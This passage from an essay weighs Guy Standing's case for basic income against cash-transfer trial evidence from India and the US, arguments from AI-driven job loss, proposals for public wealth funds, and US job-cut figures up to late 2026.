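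*Basic Income* (Davala, Jhabvala and colleagues, 2015), which Standing co-wrote, describes two pilots in which about 6,000 men, women and children in nine villages received monthly cash. In the main pilot, the team chose eight villages at random to get the money and twelve similar ones for comparison. Every listed resident of the eight villages qualified. Adults got 200 rupees a month and children 100, rising later to 300 and 150, and the payments lasted about 18 months. For poorer families, this came to between a fifth and a third of their income. A smaller pilot compared one tribal village that got the money with one that did not.

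Many people changed the kind of work they did, but they did not stop working. By the end of the main pilot, 17% of people in the paid villages worked mainly as casual labourers, against 22% in the comparison villages, and 33% worked mainly for themselves, against 27%. The change was much larger in the paid tribal village, where the share of people who were mainly wage labourers fell from 55% to 27% and the share who mainly farmed their own land rose from 40% to 62%. These figures barely moved in the comparison village. Many families already owned land but had not been able to afford seeds, fertiliser or animals. The number of goats and chickens in the paid village rose from 424 to 633.

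Davala and colleagues also found that women worked more hours, with no clear change for men. But they warn that data on hours are unreliable, and they dismissed their own baseline figures as "useless". The tribal result comes from a single pair of villages, so a good harvest or a new road in one of them could have affected it. The team also included committed supporters of the policy. Still, it is easy to see why the money led to more work, since a farmer who buys a goat has to look after it. A London cleaner with an extra £50 a week usually has no farm to spend it on.

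The American trial that Vivalt and colleagues studied had a different result. Two non-profits in Texas and Illinois gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes, chosen at random from 3,000 participants. The other 2,000 got $50 a month. All were 21 to 40 years old when they joined, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%.

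Vivalt and colleagues report in the January 2026 revision of their paper that the payments reduced the share of recipients in work by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Household income, excluding the payments, fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received.

The researchers also looked for gains that might make up for this. Recipients took longer to find work but did not end up in better jobs. They showed more interest in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one. Younger recipients showed signs of getting more education, though the effect across all recipients was not significant. The largest increase was in leisure, and the researchers could rule out even a small rise in time spent on childcare. This is a problem for Standing's argument that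 people who do less paid labour will do more of other kinds of work.

Standing (2024) answered the first version of the paper in *A US Basic Income Experiment that Wasn't*. He had taken part in early discussions about the project, and objected that it never tested a basic income. The money went only to people on low incomes, and to one person per household. The few recipients were scattered across 19 counties, so the project could not show what happens when a whole community has more to spend. Some recipients in Texas might also have lost means-tested benefits by earning more, which would have given them a reason to work less.

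These are good reasons not to treat the trial as a forecast of what a national basic income would do. His other replies are weaker. He points out that employment among recipients rose during the trial, but it rose more in the comparison group. He also suggests that the missing time was about what recipients spent filling in diaries for the researchers, but the comparison group filled in the same diaries.

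The mental health results are also a problem for Standing. Recipients' mental health improved in the first year and then stopped improving, which he explains by saying it "had already improved". But according to Vivalt and colleagues, recipients' well-being fell back to the level of the comparison group. That counts against his third ethical ground, at least for a payment that people know will end after three years. A permanent income might give more lasting security, but it might also lead people to cut their hours further, since they would not have to worry about finding a job when the money stopped.

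Standing wants people to be able to turn down labour they dislike, so an hour or two of extra leisure each week does not weaken the argument from freedom. It does make the policy more expensive, because people who earn less pay less tax. That loss would affect a basic income funded mainly by abolishing tax reliefs much more than one funded by rent.

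## The case from AI job loss, and where it parts from Standing

Working an hour or two less each week matters only while employers want those hours. People whose argument starts from AI job loss, including some who run the companies that build AI, think employers may one day stop wanting that work. They disagree about how to respond. One economist who takes mass unemployment very seriously does not want a basic income in Standing's sense.

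### Customers without wages

Martin Ford, a futurist who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, worries about who will buy what the machines make. In an Al Jazeera report that Mureithi summarises, Ford argues that consumers will need another source of purchasing power if jobs no longer provide it.

Suppose a small country produces £50 million of goods a year. Firms pay £30 million in wages, which the workers spend, and the owners spend their £20 million of profit. Then machines let the firms make the same goods while paying only £10 million in wages. If the owners still spend only £20 million, £20 million of goods will go unsold and the firms will cut production. If the government taxes the unspent money and pays it out in cash, people can buy the goods.

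This works only if the owners leave money unspent. Carlsson-Szlezak (2020), the chief economist of Boston Consulting Group, raised the point in *Book Interview* with Daniel Susskind, an economist who had recently published *A World Without Work*. Carlsson-Szlezak argued that owners have to spend or invest their income, so it becomes somebody else's income and should eventually pay for some kind of labour, perhaps personal services nobody has thought of yet. Machines also make goods cheaper, as they did with cars.

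Susskind agreed that owners would hire some people, but doubted that they would hire everyone who wanted a job. He added that education and healthcare have become more expensive, particularly in the United States, and that cheap goods are fine for people who can afford them. His argument is stronger than the one about unsold goods, because it holds even if the owners spend all their money. If they bought £20 million of yachts and data centres, the firms would sell all they made and the former workers would still be poor.

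Susskind (2026), in a Gresham College lecture that shares the title of his book *A World Without Work*, explains why fears of job loss might be justified this time. Machines *substitute* for people when they take over a task, and *complement* people when they raise the demand for human labour at other tasks. Earlier generations worried too much because they overlooked the complementing effect. Susskind thinks better machines could gradually weaken that effect by taking on the other tasks as well. He separates *frictional* technological unemployment, where there are enough jobs but people lack the skills or live in the wrong place, from *structural* technological unemployment, where there are too few jobs. He considers the structural kind possible but not inevitable.

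Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also makes a conditional case. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he sees a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses, because AI may replace human thinking in general and may spread faster than workers can adapt. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he thinks a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, and he mentions basic income as one way to provide it.

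Elon Musk makes an unconditional forecast. Knight reports that he expects work to become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and says there will be a "universal high income".

### Whether to wait for the job losses

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Amodei's essay, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends training grants, incentives for firms to keep their staff, and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. At about 10%, it prioritizes more generous unemployment insurance. Basic income is an option only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, alongside sovereign wealth funds and shared equity. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), below the mildest of these scenarios.

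A good argument for waiting is that compensating only people who lose income would cost far less than paying everyone. Someone whose salary falls from $60,000 to $45,000 would get $15,000 a year from full wage insurance, so helping a million such people would cost $15 billion a year. Giving $15,000 to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.9 trillion a year, and most of them would not have lost anything.

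But wage insurance does not help a graduate who has never had a salary. Anthropic also acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, and wants governments to watch for this. It still treats high unemployment as the clearest sign of trouble, whereas Standing thinks the trouble began decades ago, while most people had jobs.

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a political reason not to wait. In an interview with Rogelberg (2026), *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, Marinescu worries that the people who gain from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Nobody yet knows exactly who will win or lose, so more people now have a reason to agree to share. This argument supports Standing's idea of basic income as "preparatory insurance", and it should appeal even to someone who cares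 only about job losses.

Standing and Amodei also differ on whether to slow job losses. Amodei would accept some inefficiency to do so, while Standing would rather let machines take over unpleasant labour and give people an income that does not depend on doing it.

### How large the payment must be

Rogelberg notes that Musk has given few details about his idea of a universal high income. Musk has also predicted that money will become irrelevant, and if it does, it is hard to see what purpose the income would serve.

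A high income may simply be a basic income in a much richer country, as Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in a footnote to *Controlling the capital after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all mental tasks, and their definition also includes robots that can do the physical ones. Paying 50 million adults £50 a week takes 6.5% of a £2,000 billion economy. If the economy were ten times as large, the same 6.5% would pay each adult £500 a week.

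People who want basic income to replace wages need to forecast both that AI will take many jobs and that it will make the economy grow very fast. Amodei expects fast growth to provide the tax revenue. If AI took half of all jobs and the economy stayed the same size, paying every adult £500 a week would cost 65% of GDP. Standing's £50 a week depends on neither forecast, but it is too little to live on.

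### Who has a claim to the money

The long-term support Amodei proposes is for people who have lost out because employers need less labour. Lord Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, had a similar purpose in January 2026 when he suggested "some sort of UBI" to reduce the harm when industries disappear. A payment only to workers in those industries would be compensation, not a basic income.

Two American non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, already run a scheme of this kind. According to BIEN's *UBI was already justified* (2026), they pay $1,000 a month for a year to workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. They planned to help between 25 and 50 people, and their initial $300,000 is enough for 25. A national version would have to decide who counts as a victim. *UBI was already justified* raises the cases of a freelancer whose rates collapse and a graduate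 who never gets a first job. Standing's proposal avoids this problem because everyone would receive a share of common wealth, whether or not AI had harmed them.

In Ford's argument about demand, people get the money because firms need customers, not because they have a right to it or are owed compensation. If the government could keep up demand just as well by building railways, the argument would give nobody a claim to cash.

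Susskind wants people to do something in return for a basic income. Speaking to Carlsson-Szlezak in 2020, he liked basic income as a way to share out income when wages no longer could, but he objected to giving it to everyone unconditionally. He thinks social solidarity depends on a feeling that everyone is contributing. He proposed a *conditional basic income*, which people would get partly in return for contributions outside the economy, such as volunteering. He said about 15 million people in Britain already volunteered regularly.

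Carlsson-Szlezak objected that somebody else would then decide which activities are meaningful. Susskind accepted that society would tell people how to spend part of their spare time. Standing could hardly accept this, since he wants people to be free to refuse such demands. An official would also have to decide whether looking after a sister or running a chess club counts. But Susskind's worry is reasonable, and the American trial, in which recipients mostly gained leisure, would not reassure him.

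His position also shows that mass unemployment would not be enough to establish the case for basic income.

### Who owns the machines

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped fund the American trial that Vivalt and colleagues studied. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he said on 30 April 2026 that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as before. Knight reports that Altman does not think fixed cash payments are enough on their own and now favours ownership, either through "universal basic compute", a share of AI computing power for everyone, or through public wealth funds.

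OpenAI includes the fund among its own policy ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to extracts in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Altman has also suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

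A 5% stake would pay each person little. If the companies were worth $5 trillion in total, the public would own $250 billion. At a 4% return, that would yield $10 billion a year, or about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would require the companies to be worth about 400 times as much.

But Trammell and Ho argue that ownership gives people more than money. With a basic income, citizens depend on the government to keep taxing firms and paying out the proceeds. A public fund that owns shares can vote on how a company behaves and still collect dividends if the company moves abroad. Citizens who own the shares themselves do not need the government to pass the dividends on.

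This matters most if people's labour becomes worthless and they can no longer strike. Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect the payments to stop, since rich countries already support elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. But in those countries, most other adults still have jobs and the power that comes with them.

Trammell and Ho place basic income and public wealth funds at different points on a scale of control, but Standing wants to combine them in a publicly owned fund that pays a regular income. Altman has moved towards Standing on public ownership, though they still differ over the reason for it. Standing would charge companies for using what belongs to everyone. Altman's 5% looks more like a gift, and OpenAI wants AI companies to help decide how to start the fund.

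### Standing's signature

Standing is a founding signatory of *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, along with Ford and Andrew Yang, who ran for president on the threat of automation. Much of the text resembles Standing's own arguments. The signatories argue that AI was trained on everyone's writing and art and grew out of publicly funded research, so its gains are a "rightful inheritance". They want people to be able to refuse bad jobs, and they describe parents and carers as workers. They also say basic income "need not wait for AI to justify it".

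The signatories also make Ford's argument, since they want to give people the purchasing power to obtain what machines create. They add that machines are approaching the ability to make almost anything with minimal human labour, a forecast Standing has been careful to avoid in his own essays.

By signing, Standing publicly agreed that AI makes basic income urgent and showed that he could work with people whose case for it starts from automation. He may still not expect mass unemployment, because people often sign joint statements without agreeing with every sentence. Founding signatories also commit to sharing some of their income or wealth. Some list a percentage, but Standing's entry has no amount and no comment. Both the amount and the project were optional.

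### The jobs evidence to December 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News. Unemployment still fell, from 4.1% to 4%. It has been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This is not mass unemployment, but the rate excludes people who have stopped looking for a job. If five people in a workforce of 100 are unemployed and two of them stop looking, the rate drops from 5% to about 3%, although nobody has found work. The rate also doesn't measure how secure people's jobs are, so a low rate is not evidence against Standing's account of insecurity.

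Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). The total for the first 11 months of the year was 692,510, down 41% from the same months of 2025. But more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been very high the year before. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts.

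Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, and for 142,393 of the cuts since January, or 21%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The total blamed on AI since January is 160% higher than a year earlier but still equals fewer than one in every thousand American jobs.

Employers' explanations are also weak evidence of what AI has done. A company may blame AI for job cuts it is making to save money, and some announced cuts are still years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out contractors who lose work and people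 whom firms never hire. For now, the count fits growing insecurity better than mass unemployment.

A drop in hiring may matter more than layoffs. The article BIEN published cites Anthropic research that found no clear effect on unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that workers aged 22 to 25 were entering those occupations at lower rates. 中财网 likewise reports that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but a larger effect on people early in their careers. Firms may also hire fewer beginners for reasons unrelated to AI.

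So far, this evidence fits both accounts. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but serves coffee counts as employed, and may well have joined Standing's precariat. Amodei could see the same graduate as an early sign that employers need less human thinking. The two accounts would diverge if machines also started to take jobs like serving coffee.

Forecasts do not settle the matter either. According to Susskind, the leaders of large technology companies expect to build an AI within five to ten years that can outperform people at every economically useful task. If they are right, mass unemployment becomes much more likely, but they are forecasting AI's abilities, not employment. Employers could lay off many workers long before AI reached that point, or keep them for years afterwards.

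### Whether the old caution is out of date

The June 2026 article on BIEN's website also includes the Basic Income Canada Network's warning that "caution is not denial" and that advocates should now update. The article does not name Standing, and BIEN publishes such pieces as their authors' opinions.

The author was writing just after employers had blamed AI for 40% of the job cuts they announced in May. Judging by Challenger's running totals, the share fell to about 6% from August to October, then rose to 28% in November. These swings are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the May figure alone.

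The article's better argument, which does not depend on one month's figures, is that AI may hurt people through lower freelance rates, fewer junior openings and more unpaid retraining long before it shows up as unemployment. Unemployment insurance is little use to someone who has never had a job, while a basic income would reach them automatically.

This is close to what Standing has said about technology since at least 2016, so he could accept it with little change to his position. He would have to withdraw the word "nonsense", which he used in 2015, but his signature on the pledge suggests that he already accepts the urgency.

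But the new evidence shows at most that young workers need help soon. A benefit for young jobseekers would cost far less than paying every adult, and could give each recipient much more than £50 a week. Standing still needs his older arguments about shared wealth and freedom to explain why everyone should get the help. If AI took very few jobs, he would have to drop only the claim that AI makes basic income urgent, while people who support basic income solely because of AI would no longer have a reason to support it.
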